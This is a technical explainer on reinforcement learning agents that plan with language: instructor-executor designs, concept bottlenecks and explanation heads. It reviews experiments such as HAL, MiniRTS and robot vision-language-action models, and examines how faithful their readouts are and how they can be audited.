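# Reinforcement learning agents with language built into their architecture

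## Three ways to put language inside a reinforcement learning agent

Reinforcement learning trains software, called an agent, to act in an environment such as a game or a simulated room by strengthening behaviour that led to reward. Most agents today are neural networks, which look like long lists of numbers on the inside, so some designers build words into the network. These agents may write themselves a short instruction and then carry it out, fill in a list of named facts and use it to choose an action, or produce a caption while they act.

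Each of these designs produces a readout, meaning any words or named values that someone offers as an account of the agent's state, plan or reasons. The network's wiring determines whether the words influence the action or could be deleted without changing what the agent does.

### What an agent computes

At each time step the agent receives an observation $o$, such as a camera image, and takes an action $a$. The environment returns a reward $r$, a single number. The policy is the function that maps what the agent observes to what it does. Its usual notation is $\pi(a \mid o)$, the probability of each action given the observation. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected sum of future rewards, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. The value of a situation is that expected sum:

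$$V = \mathbb{E}\left[r_{t+1} + \gamma\, r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots\right]$$

Suppose an agent is in a small grid of squares that contains a key and a locked door. The agent can move forward, turn, pick things up, put them down and operate whatever is in front of it. It earns a reward of 1 for opening the door and nothing before that. If $\gamma$ is 0.99 and the agent needs ten more actions to open the door, the value is $0.99^9$, or about 0.91. The environment does not supply this value, so part of the network learns to estimate it. Training uses the estimate to judge whether an action turned out better or worse than expected.

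One observation is often not enough to act on. An agent that sees only a few squares, for example, may lose sight of the key when it turns. The network therefore keeps a hidden state, a vector of numbers that summarises what has happened so far, and computes both the policy and the value estimate from it. *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (Nasir, James and colleagues, 2026) uses a vector of 72 numbers in the smaller version of its agent and 144 in the larger.

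Ordinary training doesn't tie any of those numbers to a word. It rewards actions, and many different hidden states can support the same actions. An engineer could mix all 72 numbers with an invertible linear map, undo the map in the layers that read them, and get an agent that behaves exactly as before. The fact that the agent is carrying the key may therefore be spread over dozens of numbers, each of which also helps encode other facts.

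Post hoc decoding uses a separate tool to try to recover such facts from an already trained agent. The simplest tool is a probe. The engineer runs the agent, records many hidden states, labels each one ("carrying the key: yes") and fits a small classifier to predict the labels from the states. The method is attractive because it leaves the agent unchanged. *Now You See Me (CME)* (2020), which extracts concepts from trained networks, describes its approach as requiring much less computation than building a network around concepts from the start.

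A probe can only recover information that the network learned to represent in training. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) compared probes on ordinary image classifiers with networks trained to predict the same concepts. On bird photographs, the probes got 9.3% of the attributes wrong, while the networks trained on the concepts got 3.4% or less wrong. In agents, what a probe can recover depends on the task and the training algorithm. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) found that PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, already made the task's true state recoverable when complexity was low. Adding a loss for predicting the state helped more when complexity was high or the algorithm was weaker. In the grid worlds of Nasir and colleagues, where reward comes only at the end, the subgoal an agent had reached could not be recovered after training with plain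 PPO. Even when a probe succeeds, the policy may not use the information it recovers.

### The key and the door, wired three ways

The alternative is to put the words in before training. In the diagrams below, "observation" stands for everything the agent has observed so far.

```
Latent-language policy      observation → instruction → action

Concept-bottleneck policy   observation → concept values → action

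Explanation head            observation → hidden state → action


hidden state → explanation
```

A latent-language policy has two levels. The instructor, its upper part, takes the observation and writes an instruction $m$, say "fetch the key". The executor, its lower part, turns the instruction into an action. Jacob, Lewis and Andreas (2021), in *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift*, write the instructor as $I$ and the executor as $E$. In the strictest form of the design, which they use for a toy game, the policy is

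$$\pi(a \mid o) = \sum_m I(m \mid o)\, E(a \mid m)$$

where the sum runs over every instruction the instructor could issue. There is an arrow from observation to instruction and one from instruction to action, and no arrow from observation to action. If someone replaces "fetch the key" with "open the door", the executor has nothing else to go on.

A concept-bottleneck policy puts a list of named concept values $c$ in the same position: "carrying the key", "door open", the agent's row and column. One function, $g$, predicts the values from the observation, and another, $f$, chooses the action from the values:

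$$\pi(a \mid o) = \sum_c g(c \mid o)\, f(a \mid c)$$

When $g$ outputs a single set of values, this shortens to $\pi(o) = f(g(o))$, the form that *LICORICE* (Ye, Milani and colleagues, 2024) uses. One of its test environments, DoorKey, is a version of the key-and-door task in which the agent receives an image and the bottleneck holds twelve concepts. In the two situations the paper illustrates, overwriting only the value for whether the door was open changed the agent's action. The strict wiring also restricts the designer, because $f$ can respond only to concepts on the list; if the list omits the key's position, the policy has no proper way to steer towards the key.

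An explanation head is an extra output that produces a caption or explanation $e$ from the same hidden state $h$ that the policy uses. Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, attach a small text generator to the agent's memory, beside the outputs for policy and value. The action and the explanation then branch apart:

$$p(a, e \mid o) = \pi(a \mid h)\, q(e \mid h), \qquad h = h(o)$$

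Summing over all possible explanations removes $q$ and leaves $\pi(a \mid h)$, so deleting the explanation or replacing it with a false one cannot change the action at that step. Koh and colleagues make the same point about classifiers that predict concepts as a side output, where editing a predicted concept does not change the predicted label.

The words do have an influence earlier, during training. The designer adds a text loss to the reinforcement learning loss,

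$$L = L_{\text{RL}} + \lambda L_{\text{text}}$$

and the text loss reshapes the hidden state that both branches share. This is the real difference between an explanation head and a probe. Once training is over, the two have the same arrows. Nasir and colleagues, whose agent has such a head, acknowledge that heads of this kind "do not affect how the agent acts at inference time". They also describe the text as a readable account of the agent's beliefs. Both statements can hold only if "beliefs" means whatever a decoder can extract from the hidden state, used or unused.

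A network's language channel is the part that holds instructions, concept values or explanations in human-readable form. A language channel is on the action path if the agent uses its content to compute the action. The instruction and the concept values above are on the action path, but the explanation is not.

The concepts in a bottleneck are not always readable. *Prism* (2026) places a concept bottleneck inside a Go-playing agent and refers to the concepts by number. Concept C16 was active in 15.4% of states. When random legal moves replaced the agent's own moves in those states, its win rate against the program GnuGo fell from 100% to 51.8%. The states that C16 picks out matter to the agent's play, but the label doesn't describe what they have in common, so someone still has to work that out afterwards.

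### Bypasses

Real systems often add an arrow. An executor that receives only the sentence "fetch the key" cannot tell whether to turn left or right, since the sentence does not include the position of the key. Either the instructor must spell out every turn, at which point the instructions stop being a plan, or the executor must see the grid as well. Jacob and colleagues take the second course in their general definition:

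$$\pi(a \mid o) = \sum_m I(m \mid o)\, E(a \mid m, o)$$

The extra $o$ is a bypass that lets observations influence the action without passing through the language channel. It is hard to avoid in any large task. In the strategy game that Jacob and colleagues study, the instructor picks from 500 sentences, while the executor may have as many as $10^{24}$ actions available on a single turn. Without the bypass, the executor would have only 500 fixed patterns of response, one per sentence, regardless of what was happening on the battlefield.

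In the extreme case, a bypass lets training produce an executor that ignores the instruction, so that $E(a \mid m, o) = E(a \mid o)$. Because the instructor's probabilities add up to 1, they drop out of the sum, and the policy becomes $E(a \mid o)$. The agent still prints "fetch the key" at every step, and the sentence is still formally an input to the executor, but it has no effect on the action. Most agents will fall somewhere between ignoring the instruction and always following it, and the diagram cannot show where. To find out, researchers have to overwrite the content of the language channel and observe what the agent then does.

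Concept bottleneck models can also have a direct path from the input to the output. Koh and colleagues discuss models that predict the concepts and then use both the concepts and the raw input. Editing a concept changes the output of such a model, but the raw input still affects the output through what they call a side channel, so nobody can test one concept in isolation. Someone judging an agent therefore first needs a complete list of the inputs used to choose the action, including any memory of earlier observations.

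### Origins

The people behind these designs mostly wanted better learning. Hermann, Hill and colleagues (2017), in *Grounded Language Learning in a Simulated 3D World*, trained an agent to follow written instructions such as "pick the pink striped ladder". With reward alone it learned nothing, even after millions of episodes. They added several prediction tasks, including predicting the instruction's words from the image, and noted that the predicted words could also make the agent's behaviour easier to interpret. Andreas, Klein and Levine (2017), in *Learning with Latent Language*, made an agent's actions depend on a sentence. To find buried treasure, the agent sampled 100 descriptions of where it might be, tried them out over 1,000 episodes and kept the one that earned the most reward. It used that description for the whole task, whereas the instructors of Jacob and colleagues issue new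 instructions as the game goes on. Koh and colleagues revived an older idea from image recognition, with predecessors in 2009, and applied it to knee x-rays and birds. They mainly wanted to let a radiologist correct the model. Grupen (2023), in *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, used concept-bottleneck policies to study how teams of agents coordinate.

### What makes a readout faithful

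A readout is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the action. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) separates this from plausibility, which is how convincing people find it. It gives the example of a text generator trained on written explanations, whose output is mainly plausible, with no guarantee that it is faithful. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes Camburu's definition, in which a faithful account describes how the model decided, which may differ from a sound argument for the right answer.

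The key-and-door agent shows how an explanation can have some of these properties without the others. Suppose the key was in the top left corner throughout training, and the agent learned to walk to that corner regardless of what was there. Its explanation head outputs "the key is in the top left corner, so I am going there". The sentence is accurate about where the key is and where the agent is going, and most onlookers would find it plausible. But the "so" is false, because the key had no part in the decision. If someone moves the key, the agent will still walk to the empty corner.

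A concept-bottleneck policy might misread an image, set "door open" to yes and send the agent into a closed door. This readout is wrong about the world, but it is faithful if the network has no bypass and the value carries only its stated meaning, because the wrong value produced the wrong move. An engineer would much prefer this second readout because it locates the fault in the concept predictor.

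Designers usually train an agent's text for accuracy because they can label accuracy. The text in Nasir and colleagues' agent covers position, goal, subgoal, last action and inventory, and the simulator supplies nearly all the correct answers. Only the answer for whether the last action brought the agent "closer" to success comes from the agent's own value estimates. An agent can score well on this text regardless of how its policy uses the facts.

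A gain in performance from language is not evidence that the language is faithful. Lampinen and colleagues trained agents to find the odd one out among four objects. Agents that learned to predict explanations succeeded more than 90% of the time, while agents without explanations stayed near chance in the 3D version. Predicting explanations helped more than receiving them as input, even though the agents did not use the predicted sentences to choose actions. Andreas and colleagues found the opposite ordering on a text-editing task, where a model steered by a description got 76% correct, compared with 59% when descriptions were an extra training target and 62% with no language. The tasks differ too much to show which use of language is better in general.

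People who build or evaluate these agents need to know how far to trust the readout and what its drawbacks are. For instructions, trust depends on whether the executor follows them and whether the words keep their ordinary meaning during training on reward. Losing that meaning is called semantic drift. For concept values, trust depends on leakage, which is information the values carry beyond what the concepts mean. An explanation head needs separate evidence that its sentences are related to the action, because the architecture provides none. The drawbacks are lower reward than an unconstrained baseline (a comparable agent without the language channel), slower decisions, and the need for labels. The number of labels depends heavily on the training method. On DoorKey, Ye and colleagues reached 99% of the maximum reward with 300 concept labels, while an earlier method with a similar reward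 used about four million.

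## Building an agent that plans by writing instructions to itself

A latent-language policy needs a link between sentences and situations, which ordinary reinforcement learning environments do not supply. With that link, the executor can learn to act on sentences and the instructor can learn which sentence to issue.

Jiang, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Language as an Abstraction for Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built an agent in this order. They call the method Hierarchical Abstraction with Language, or HAL. The agent rearranges objects on a simulated surface by pushing them. The simpler version has five coloured balls. The agent observes their coordinates, and each of its 40 actions pushes one ball in one of eight directions. In the image version, the agent receives a 64-by-64-pixel image and chooses among 800 pushes.

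### Connecting sentences to states

HAL relies on two functions. The first, $\Omega(s)$, returns statements about a state $s$. The second, $\Psi(s, g)$, returns 1 if the state satisfies an instruction $g$ and 0 if it does not. In the experiments, both are programs that read the simulator's record of where the objects are. Before each push, the environment lists statements that are false, and after the push it checks which of them have become true.

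The instructions are phrased as questions, and the agent carries one out by making the answer yes. The programs also determine what the words mean. The simulator counts one object as behind another only if it is within a maximum distance and close enough to straight behind. A ball at the far edge of the surface may not count as behind the green one, even if any onlooker would say it was. Anyone reading this agent's instructions needs those definitions to understand them.

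For real camera images, Jiang and colleagues suggest replacing the programs with a captioning model and a question-answering model, but they leave this to future work. The executor would then learn those models' mistakes as part of the language.

### Training the executor

The executor, $\pi_l(a \mid s, g)$, takes the state and an instruction and chooses a push. The checking function supplies its reward:

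$$R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}, g) = \Psi(s_{t+1}, g)\,\bigl[1 - \Psi(s_t, g)\bigr]$$

The reward is 1 only if the instruction was unsatisfied before the push and satisfied after it. The factor in brackets prevents the executor from earning reward for an arrangement that was already there.

An untrained executor pushes balls at random and seldom satisfies its instruction, so nearly every reward is 0. The designer can't give partial credit for getting closer, as they could if the goal were a location, because there is no useful measure of distance between sentences. Jiang and colleagues solve this with hindsight instruction relabelling. The physical result of a push does not depend on which instruction the executor was given, so a push that failed one instruction can be reused as a successful example of another.

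In the paper's illustration, a push fails to satisfy the current instruction but ends with a cyan rubber ball behind a green sphere. The algorithm keeps the original record, with its reward of 0, and stores a copy with the instruction "There is a green sphere; are there any rubber cyan balls behind it?" and a reward of 1. It stores a separate copy for every statement that the push made true.

The algorithm also gives credit to earlier pushes. For each step, it samples four later steps at which some statement became true. It stores the earlier push with that statement as its instruction, and discounts the reward by the number of steps in between. With the paper's discount factor of 0.9, a push made three steps before the ball ended up behind the sphere would get a reward of $0.9^3$, or about 0.73. The printed pseudocode multiplies the discount by the reward recorded for the original instruction,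 which would usually be 0, so anyone reimplementing the method would probably need to replace that reward with 1.

Relabelling requires a learning algorithm that can use old records. HAL uses Double DQN, which estimates the future reward of each available action and learns from a store of two million past transitions. In the experiments with images, Jiang and colleagues also gave a bonus of 0.25 for moving any object, and added records in which the instruction was just the moved object's name.

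They tested the executor by counting how many instructions it completed in 100 steps. To find out whether sentence structure mattered, they trained another executor on compressed codes. Each code was a vector from which a network could recover the original sentence without error, so it held the same information but not in words. The table gives the average number of completed instructions.

| Executor's input | Random split: trained | Random split: held out | "Red" split: trained | "Red" split: held out |
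|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 21.50 | 21.49 | 20.09 | 8.13 |
| Compressed codes | 6.26 | 5.78 | 7.54 | 0.76 |
| Random baseline | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.18 |

The researchers held out a random 30% of 600 instructions for one split and every instruction with the word "red" in its first half for the other. On the held-out "red" instructions, the executor that read sentences lost about 60% of its score, compared with 90% when it was given compressed codes. With sentences, it partly generalized to new combinations of familiar words.

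Sentences are not always the better input for learning. When Jiang and colleagues replaced each instruction with an arbitrary number, the executor did at least as well as with language while the list of instructions was short. As the list grew, its performance fell, while that of the executor that read sentences improved. An executor that received the words without their order levelled off at about eight instructions per episode. A builder who needs only a few commands might therefore find sentences easier to read but no better for learning.

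### Training the instructor

The instructor, $\pi_h(g \mid s)$, treats the finished executor as part of the environment. It picks an instruction from its plan space of 80 sentences, or 240 in a version with more varied objects. The executor then makes five pushes before the instructor picks again. The instructor also learns by Double DQN, but its reward comes from the overall task. It receives $-10$ at each step until all the task's conditions hold, and 0 after that. One task sets ten conditions on the five balls, such as having the red ball to the right of the purple one.

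This gives the instructor a much shorter problem, since a solution that takes 50 pushes requires only ten decisions from it. When the instructor explores at random, it also tries meaningful rearrangements, whereas an agent without an instructor tries single pushes.

Jiang and colleagues compared HAL with three alternatives on three tasks, using coordinates as input:

- A flat agent, with Double DQN but no instructor, solved two of the tasks.
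- HIRO, in which the upper level sets a goal state (here ten numbers giving the balls' desired positions), solved none.
- Option-Critic, which has to discover its own subskills from the task reward, solved none.

HAL solved all three tasks using the same executor for each. With images as input, HAL again solved all three, while the flat agent made no progress.

The comparison favours HAL, because the program that checks sentences gave its executor a great deal of help that HIRO and Option-Critic did not have. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that such methods are difficult to compare like for like. The experiment with compressed codes gives cleaner evidence about language itself, since both executors received the same supervision, but it covers only the lower level. On three further tasks with objects of varying shape and colour, the instructor had trouble learning from images, so the researchers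 gave it the objects' true positions, colours and shapes.

### Learning the language from people

Few environments come with a program that can check sentences. Ahuja, Kopparapu and colleagues (2023), in *Hierarchical reinforcement learning with natural language subgoals*, collected the language from pairs of people instead. One person, the Setter, watched a simulated 3D room and typed instructions. The other, the Solver, carried them out by controlling a body in the room. In each task, the agent had to reach a golden apple behind a gate, which opened when an object of the right colour was on its sensor. In the hard versions, the agent had to explore to find out which of several objects it needed.

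The Solver's recordings train the executor by imitation. Given the images so far and the current sentence, it learns to predict what the Solver did. The researchers then freeze the executor, which means that no later training changes its weights. The Setter's sentences train the instructor, which writes a new instruction every eight time steps and has a loss with two terms:

$$L = w_{\text{BC}}\, L_{\text{BC}} + w_{\text{RL}}\, L_{\text{RL}}$$

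The imitation term, $L_{\text{BC}}$, favours the sentences that the Setter wrote in the same situation. The reinforcement learning term, $L_{\text{RL}}$, favours sentences that led to more reward than expected. With only one of these terms, the agent learned none of the four tasks in the training time allowed. When one term outweighed the other by 1,000 to 1, the agent did reasonably well on the easy tasks but not on the hard ones.

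Their flat agent had access to the same data. It chose a movement at every time step, learned from both imitation and reward, and had an extra output that predicted the Setter's sentences, much like an explanation head. It learned the easy tasks but not the hard ones. Removing the language output, or giving it five times the weight, either made no difference or lowered performance. In this environment, sentences were far more useful when the agent used them to choose its actions than when it only predicted them as an extra output.

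Collecting an instruction for every stretch of behaviour takes a lot of human work. Sharma, Torralba and Andreas (2021), in *Skill Induction and Planning with Latent Language*, needed written instructions for only about 10% of their demonstrations. They used ALFRED, a simulated household in which an agent has to complete tasks such as heating an apple. Their training set contained 2,000 demonstrations with instructions and 19,000 without, and none of them marked which actions belonged to which instruction. Training repeats three steps:

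1. Divide each demonstration into segments, choosing the boundaries that make the recorded actions most probable under the current executor.
2. Use a separate network to write an instruction for each segment that lacks one, based on the goal, the segment's actions and the actions that follow.
3. Train the instructor to predict the instructions from the goal, and the executor to predict the actions from the instructions.

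An untrained executor cannot find sensible boundaries, so a simple statistical model makes the initial division. Both levels start from a small pretrained language model and learn entirely by imitation.

With 10% of the instructions, the agent's predicted actions exactly matched the demonstration on 56% of subtasks, compared with 58% when it had all of them. Training on the annotated demonstrations alone gave 52%, and starting without the pretrained language model gave 49%. In the simulator, the agent trained with all the instructions completed 53% of subtasks, while a flat agent completed 25%.

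Despite those figures, the version trained with 10% of the instructions completed none of the full tasks, largely because it was bad at finding things. Because every search instruction began with "Find", Sharma and colleagues could address this by sending those instructions to a different navigation system, without changing the rest of the agent. Success on full tasks rose to 16.1%, and to 40.4% with a planner that had the true layout of the environment.

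The design also shows that an instruction may reveal little about what the agent has observed. This instructor receives only the goal and its own earlier instructions, and cannot see the room. When it writes "pick up the apple that is in the trash can", the location is a guess based on its training data, but the instruction still determines what the executor tries to do.

### Subtask sentences in robot models

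Many recent robots use a similar design on a much larger scale. They run on vision-language-action models, which are policies built on a network pretrained on images and text. *π0.5* (2025) describes one from the company Physical Intelligence. A single network first writes a subtask and then predicts the robot's movements. If $\ell$ is the overall command ("clean the bedroom") and $\hat\ell$ is the subtask ("pick up pillow"), then

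$$\pi(a, \hat\ell \mid o, \ell) = \pi(a \mid o, \hat\ell)\;\pi(\hat\ell \mid o, \ell)$$

The movements depend on the camera images and the subtask but not directly on the overall command. Both levels learn by imitation. Annotators labelled the subtasks in robot recordings, and expert users provided more examples by instructing the robot one sentence at a time as it did household jobs.

To test how much the written subtask mattered, the researchers removed it and gave the overall command directly to the movement stage. This version ranked second of seven, behind the full model and ahead of a version in which a human expert chose the subtasks. A version that had never trained on subtask labels did significantly worse. Most of the benefit seems to have come from learning to predict subtasks, since the robot did nearly as well without writing any.

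This is hard to reconcile with the flat agent of Ahuja and colleagues, which gained nothing from predicting sentences. A plausible explanation is that the robot only had to imitate successful demonstrations, while their agent had to discover solutions by trial and error, which is much more efficient when an agent chooses instructions rather than movements.

*π*0.6* (2025) adds reward to the executor in this kind of model. A separate network estimates how many steps remain until the task succeeds. Training then labels each recorded action "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative", depending on whether it beat expectations by a set margin, and the robot can later act with the positive label switched on. The label comes after the subtask and before the action in the training sequence, so it affects only the predictions of actions, and the model still learns to write subtasks by imitation.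 However, the two levels share a network, so training the actions could change the subtasks indirectly. The executor also receives the overall command, so it can work out what to do without relying on the subtask.

*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) gives the executor still more inputs. Besides the command and the subtask, it can receive notes on the desired speed and quality, along with generated images of what the scene should look like shortly. The images carry details that the text omits, such as how to grip a fridge handle, so someone who reads only "open the fridge door" sees only part of the plan. Training randomly leaves out each of these inputs, so the robot can act without a subtask. A person can also talk the robot through an unfamiliar job, such as loading a sweet potato into an air fryer, and the recorded coaching is then used to train an instructor to give the instructions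 without the person.

Other models write at several levels of detail. In Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), a planning model sends an instruction such as "pack the rain jacket into the luggage" to an action model. Before it moves, the action model can write its next step and a description of the motion, which improved progress on tasks with multiple steps. In *Actions as Language* (2025), a single model writes a subtask, then a motion plan, and finally the motor commands, all as text.

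Separate instructors also remain common. *Grounding Hierarchical Vision-Language-Action Models Through Explicit Language-Action Alignment* (2026) fine-tunes one model to write instructions and another to carry them out. The executor trains on correct instructions from a dataset and receives the instructor's output only when the robot is running, so its training includes no mistaken instructions. Newer instructors also use more information to choose a subtask. According to *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026), a survey of such systems, the τ0-VLA model uses a world model, which predicts how a scene will change, to compare possible subtasks, and the MEM model keeps written summaries of past events.

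### Deciding when to issue a new instruction

The simplest rule is to give a new instruction at a fixed interval, such as every five pushes in HAL or every eight time steps in the work of Ahuja and colleagues. A shorter interval lets the instructor react sooner to mistakes, but gives it more decisions to make. A longer one may leave the executor working on an instruction it has already completed. Jiang and colleagues considered learning when to stop, but found a fixed interval good enough. With a fixed interval, the instruction may change before the executor has finished, so someone reading a log of instructions can't assume that each one was carried out.

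In Sharma and colleagues' system, the instructor writes a new instruction only after the executor produces a stop signal to mark the end of a subtask. Each instruction therefore covers a complete piece of behaviour. But if the executor gets stuck and never produces the signal, it will never receive a new instruction.

Some robot systems let the instructor decide when to change subtasks. In *Native Video-Action Pretraining for Generalizable Robot Control* (2026), the instructor fills in a "done" field, which determines whether the robot keeps its current subtask. *DSWAM* (2026) sets the timing through the training labels. A pretrained vision-language model divides videos into subtasks, and the final stretch of each subtask is labeled with the name of the next one. The instructor therefore learns to switch slightly early, so the displayed subtask may be ahead of the robot's movements around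 a switch.

### How a frozen executor protects the words

Training the executor and the instructor separately fixes the effect of each sentence before the instructor starts learning from reward. HAL's executor learned what "behind" means from the checking program, and the executor of Ahuja and colleagues learned its vocabulary from what people did when they received instructions. Reward can then change which sentence the instructor picks, but not how the executor responds to it. Ahuja and colleagues point out that the two levels therefore cannot develop a private code. Training both levels together on reward could cause semantic drift.

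Freezing the executor fixes how it responds to a sentence, but that response may not match the sentence's ordinary meaning. For example, the executor might habitually knock the blue ball to the left when told to put the red ball behind the green one. An instructor that needs the blue ball on the left could then earn reward by giving that instruction. The executor wouldn't have to complete it, because HAL's instructor can give a new instruction after five pushes. HAL's reward doesn't discourage this, but the imitation term used by Ahuja and colleagues does, because a human Setter would rarely write that sentence in that situation.

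Their instructor did adapt to its executor by using "Drop it" more often in the hard tasks, possibly to correct the executor's mistakes, but the phrase kept its usual meaning there.

A frozen executor also cannot get better at the instructions a new task needs most. Jiang and colleagues mention fine-tuning both levels together as a possible next step, but that would remove the protection that freezing provides. A builder who keeps the executor frozen can at least test it before training the instructor, by giving it every sentence in the plan space from many starting states and recording how often it carries out each one. The results remain valid as the instructor learns, as long as the instructor doesn't lead the agent into situations unlike those tested.

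## Choosing between a fixed list of instructions and freely written ones

An instructor can produce its next instruction in two ways. With a closed plan space, the designer supplies a list of sentences, and the network scores each one and picks from the list. HAL's instructor does this with its 80 or 240 sentences. With an open plan space, the network writes the sentence one word at a time. The probability of a sentence $m$ is then the product of the probabilities of its words:

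$$I(m \mid o) = \prod_t p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1}, o)$$

A fixed list covers only the instructions that someone put on it. If it contains "build 2 archers" and "build 3 archers" and the situation calls for five, the instructor has to issue both or choose something else. Freely written instructions don't have this limit. A vocabulary of 5,000 words allows about $10^{22}$ six-word sequences, although nearly all of them are gibberish.

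That size makes learning from reward much harder. An instructor with 80 sentences can try each of them in many situations and compare the results. One that writes freely makes a separate choice for every word, and the reward arrives only after the executor has acted on the whole sentence. Early in training, most of its sentences would also be unlike anything the executor had learned to follow. The household agent of Sharma and colleagues and the π0.5 robot model both learned by imitation to write their own instructions.

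A fixed list of instructions is easier to audit. An auditor can read all of it before the agent runs, test the executor on every entry and delete any that look dangerous, along with their paraphrases. If the agent writes its instructions freely, the auditor can only test a sample, and the agent may later write one that nobody has tried.

An open instructor may write something ungrammatical or ask for an object that doesn't exist, and training on reward can change both the grammar and the meaning of its instructions. Bad grammar is easy to notice, but a poor choice from a closed list is harder to spot because a person wrote every sentence on it. The log stays fluent even when the chosen sentence doesn't suit the situation, so an auditor can't use fluency as a sign that the instructor is working.

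### The MiniRTS game and its instructions

*Hierarchical Decision Making by Generating and Following Natural Language Instructions* (Hu, Gong and colleagues, 2019) compares several instructors and executors in MiniRTS, a strategy game that Jacob and colleagues later used too. Each side starts with a town hall on a randomly generated map of 32 by 32 squares. Peasants mine resources and put up buildings, which train more peasants and six kinds of fighter. Among the fighters, spearmen beat cavalry, cavalry beat swordsmen and swordsmen beat spearmen. Fog hides part of the map, so a player has to scout to find out what the enemy is building.

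The researchers collected the language from pairs of people who saw the same view of the game. The instructor typed orders and could pause the game to think, but could not move anything. The executor controlled the units and had to complete the current order rather than try to win. The pairs played 5,392 games against programmed opponents and won 58.6% of them. They produced 76,045 instructions, 50,669 of them unique. An average game lasted 16 minutes and contained 14 instructions, each corresponding to about seven low-level actions.

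Hu and colleagues built their closed lists from the 50, 250 or 500 most frequent instructions. The most frequent is "Attack.", with 527 uses. Counting exact wordings wastes entries, because different wordings can express the same plan. "Build a workshop", "Build workshop", "Make a workshop" and "Create a workshop" are all in the top 50. The published frequencies of the top 50 add up to only about 9% of the instructions that the human instructors typed. The rest include more complicated orders, such as "Send all but 1 peasant to mine".

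### The two models

The executor receives the map, the attributes of known units and the five most recent instructions. It needs the older instructions because a unit may still be carrying out one of them, such as an order to keep scouting. For each of its units, it weights the five instructions by relevance, then picks one of seven action types (such as attack, gather or move) and a target. When the researchers gave it only the latest instruction, its win rate fell from 57.9% to 52.9%. To explain what a unit did, an auditor would therefore have to consider all five instructions.

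The instructor receives a similar summary of the game, plus a running average of the enemy units it has seen and the time since its last instruction. It first decides whether to issue a new instruction. If it does, the list-based versions convert the game and each listed instruction into vectors and score each instruction by the dot product of its vector and the game's. Another version learns to predict the instruction word by word.

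Both levels learned purely by imitation. Training raised the probability that the executor assigned to the human executor's actions and that the instructor assigned to the human instructor's sentences. The game can give a reward of 1 for winning, but Hu and colleagues left reinforcement learning to future work. *Grounded Reinforcement Learning* later used the same game and dataset to train agents under human commands.

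### Sharing words between instructions

The researchers encoded instructions in three ways:

- A one-hot encoding gives each sentence its own vector, so whatever the network learns about "build 2 archers" tells it nothing about "build 3 archers". All rare sentences share a single "unknown" vector.
- A bag-of-words encoding adds up a vector for each word. Sentences with words in common get similar vectors, but the order of the words is lost.
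- A recurrent network reads the words in order, so it can distinguish "attack the dragon with the archer" from "attack the archer with the dragon".

They tested each executor against an agent that imitated human actions without using instructions. The first row below shows that agent playing itself. The other rows all use the same recurrent instructor with a list of 500 sentences. Prediction error is the negative log-likelihood of the human players' actions, so lower is better.

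| Executor | Prediction error | Wins | Losses | Draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instructions | 3.15 | 41.2% | 40.7% | 18.1% |
| One-hot | 3.05 | 49.6% | 37.9% | 12.5% |
| Bag of words | 2.89 | 54.2% | 33.9% | 11.9% |
| Recurrent | 2.88 | 57.9% | 30.5% | 11.7% |

Two equal agents would each win about 41% of the time because of the draws, so the recurrent executor's 57.9% win rate is a gain of roughly 17 percentage points.

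Sharing words between sentences accounts for most of the improvement in prediction, cutting the error from 3.05 to 2.89. Reading the words in order cuts it by only another 0.01, though it adds 3.7 points to the win rate. Word order probably matters little for most instructions in this game, since few of them would make sense with their words in a different order.

Hu and colleagues take these results as evidence that the compositional structure of language, the way sentences combine reusable parts, helps the agent generalize. But the one-hot executor is also at a disadvantage because most of the unique instructions in the dataset are rare, and it receives the same "unknown" vector for all the rare ones, so it cannot tell many of its training examples apart. The area chair at NeurIPS 2019, which published the paper, advised a weaker claim because the experiments did not study compositionality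 in detail. A reviewer suggested a stricter test, in which the agent would learn "X then Y", "Y then X" and "X then Z" before having to produce "Z then X". HAL's test on held-out "red" instructions is closer to this.

The second comparison keeps the recurrent executor and changes the instructor. Each cell gives the win rate against the agent without instructions, followed by the error in predicting what the human instructor typed. The errors are comparable only within a column, because picking the right sentence from 500 is harder than picking it from 50.

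| Instructor | 50 sentences | 250 sentences | 500 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot | 44.6% (0.662) | 49.7% (0.831) | 43.1% (0.911) |
| Bag of words | 41.3% (0.638) | 51.5% (0.792) | 50.5% (0.869) |
| Recurrent, list-based | 47.8% (0.618) | 55.4% (0.764) | 57.9% (0.826) |
| Recurrent, generating | 47.3% (0.638) | 51.1% (0.794) | 54.8% (0.857) |

Each increase in list length helped both recurrent instructors, but the one-hot instructor got worse when the list grew from 250 to 500 sentences. This is partly because the one-hot instructor learned nothing about which sentence to choose when a human instructor typed something that was not on the list. With a list of 50 sentences, it could use less than a tenth of the instructions. The other list-based instructors could still learn from these examples, because training added the person's sentence to the candidates.

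Hu and colleagues describe all their instructors as better than the agent without instructions, but the bag-of-words version with 50 sentences won about as many games as it lost (41.3% and 41.2%). They give no margins of error for the win rates, so the half-point gap between the two recurrent instructors with 50 sentences could easily be due to chance.

### The generating instructor never wrote its own sentences

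The last two rows look like a contest between a closed plan space and an open one, but both instructors were choosing from the same list. The generating instructor learned to predict words, and Hu and colleagues then used its predictions to score only the sentences on the list $S$:

$$I_S(m \mid o) = \frac{I(m \mid o)}{\sum_{m' \in S} I(m' \mid o)}$$

*Teaching AI to plan using language in a new open-source strategy game*, Facebook AI's announcement of its own work, confirms that the instructor cannot write original sentences and has to select from human examples. Another NeurIPS reviewer read the paper the same way and asked to see what would happen if the agent could write new instructions. The 57.9% and 54.8% therefore compare two ways of ranking the same 500 sentences, and don't measure how well the agent would play if it could write anything.

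The list didn't prevent bad instructions either. The instructor sometimes ordered an attack with a unit it didn't have, and the executor then played weakly. With a fixed list, a builder could write down what each instruction requires and block the impossible ones before scoring, which would be much harder with free text.

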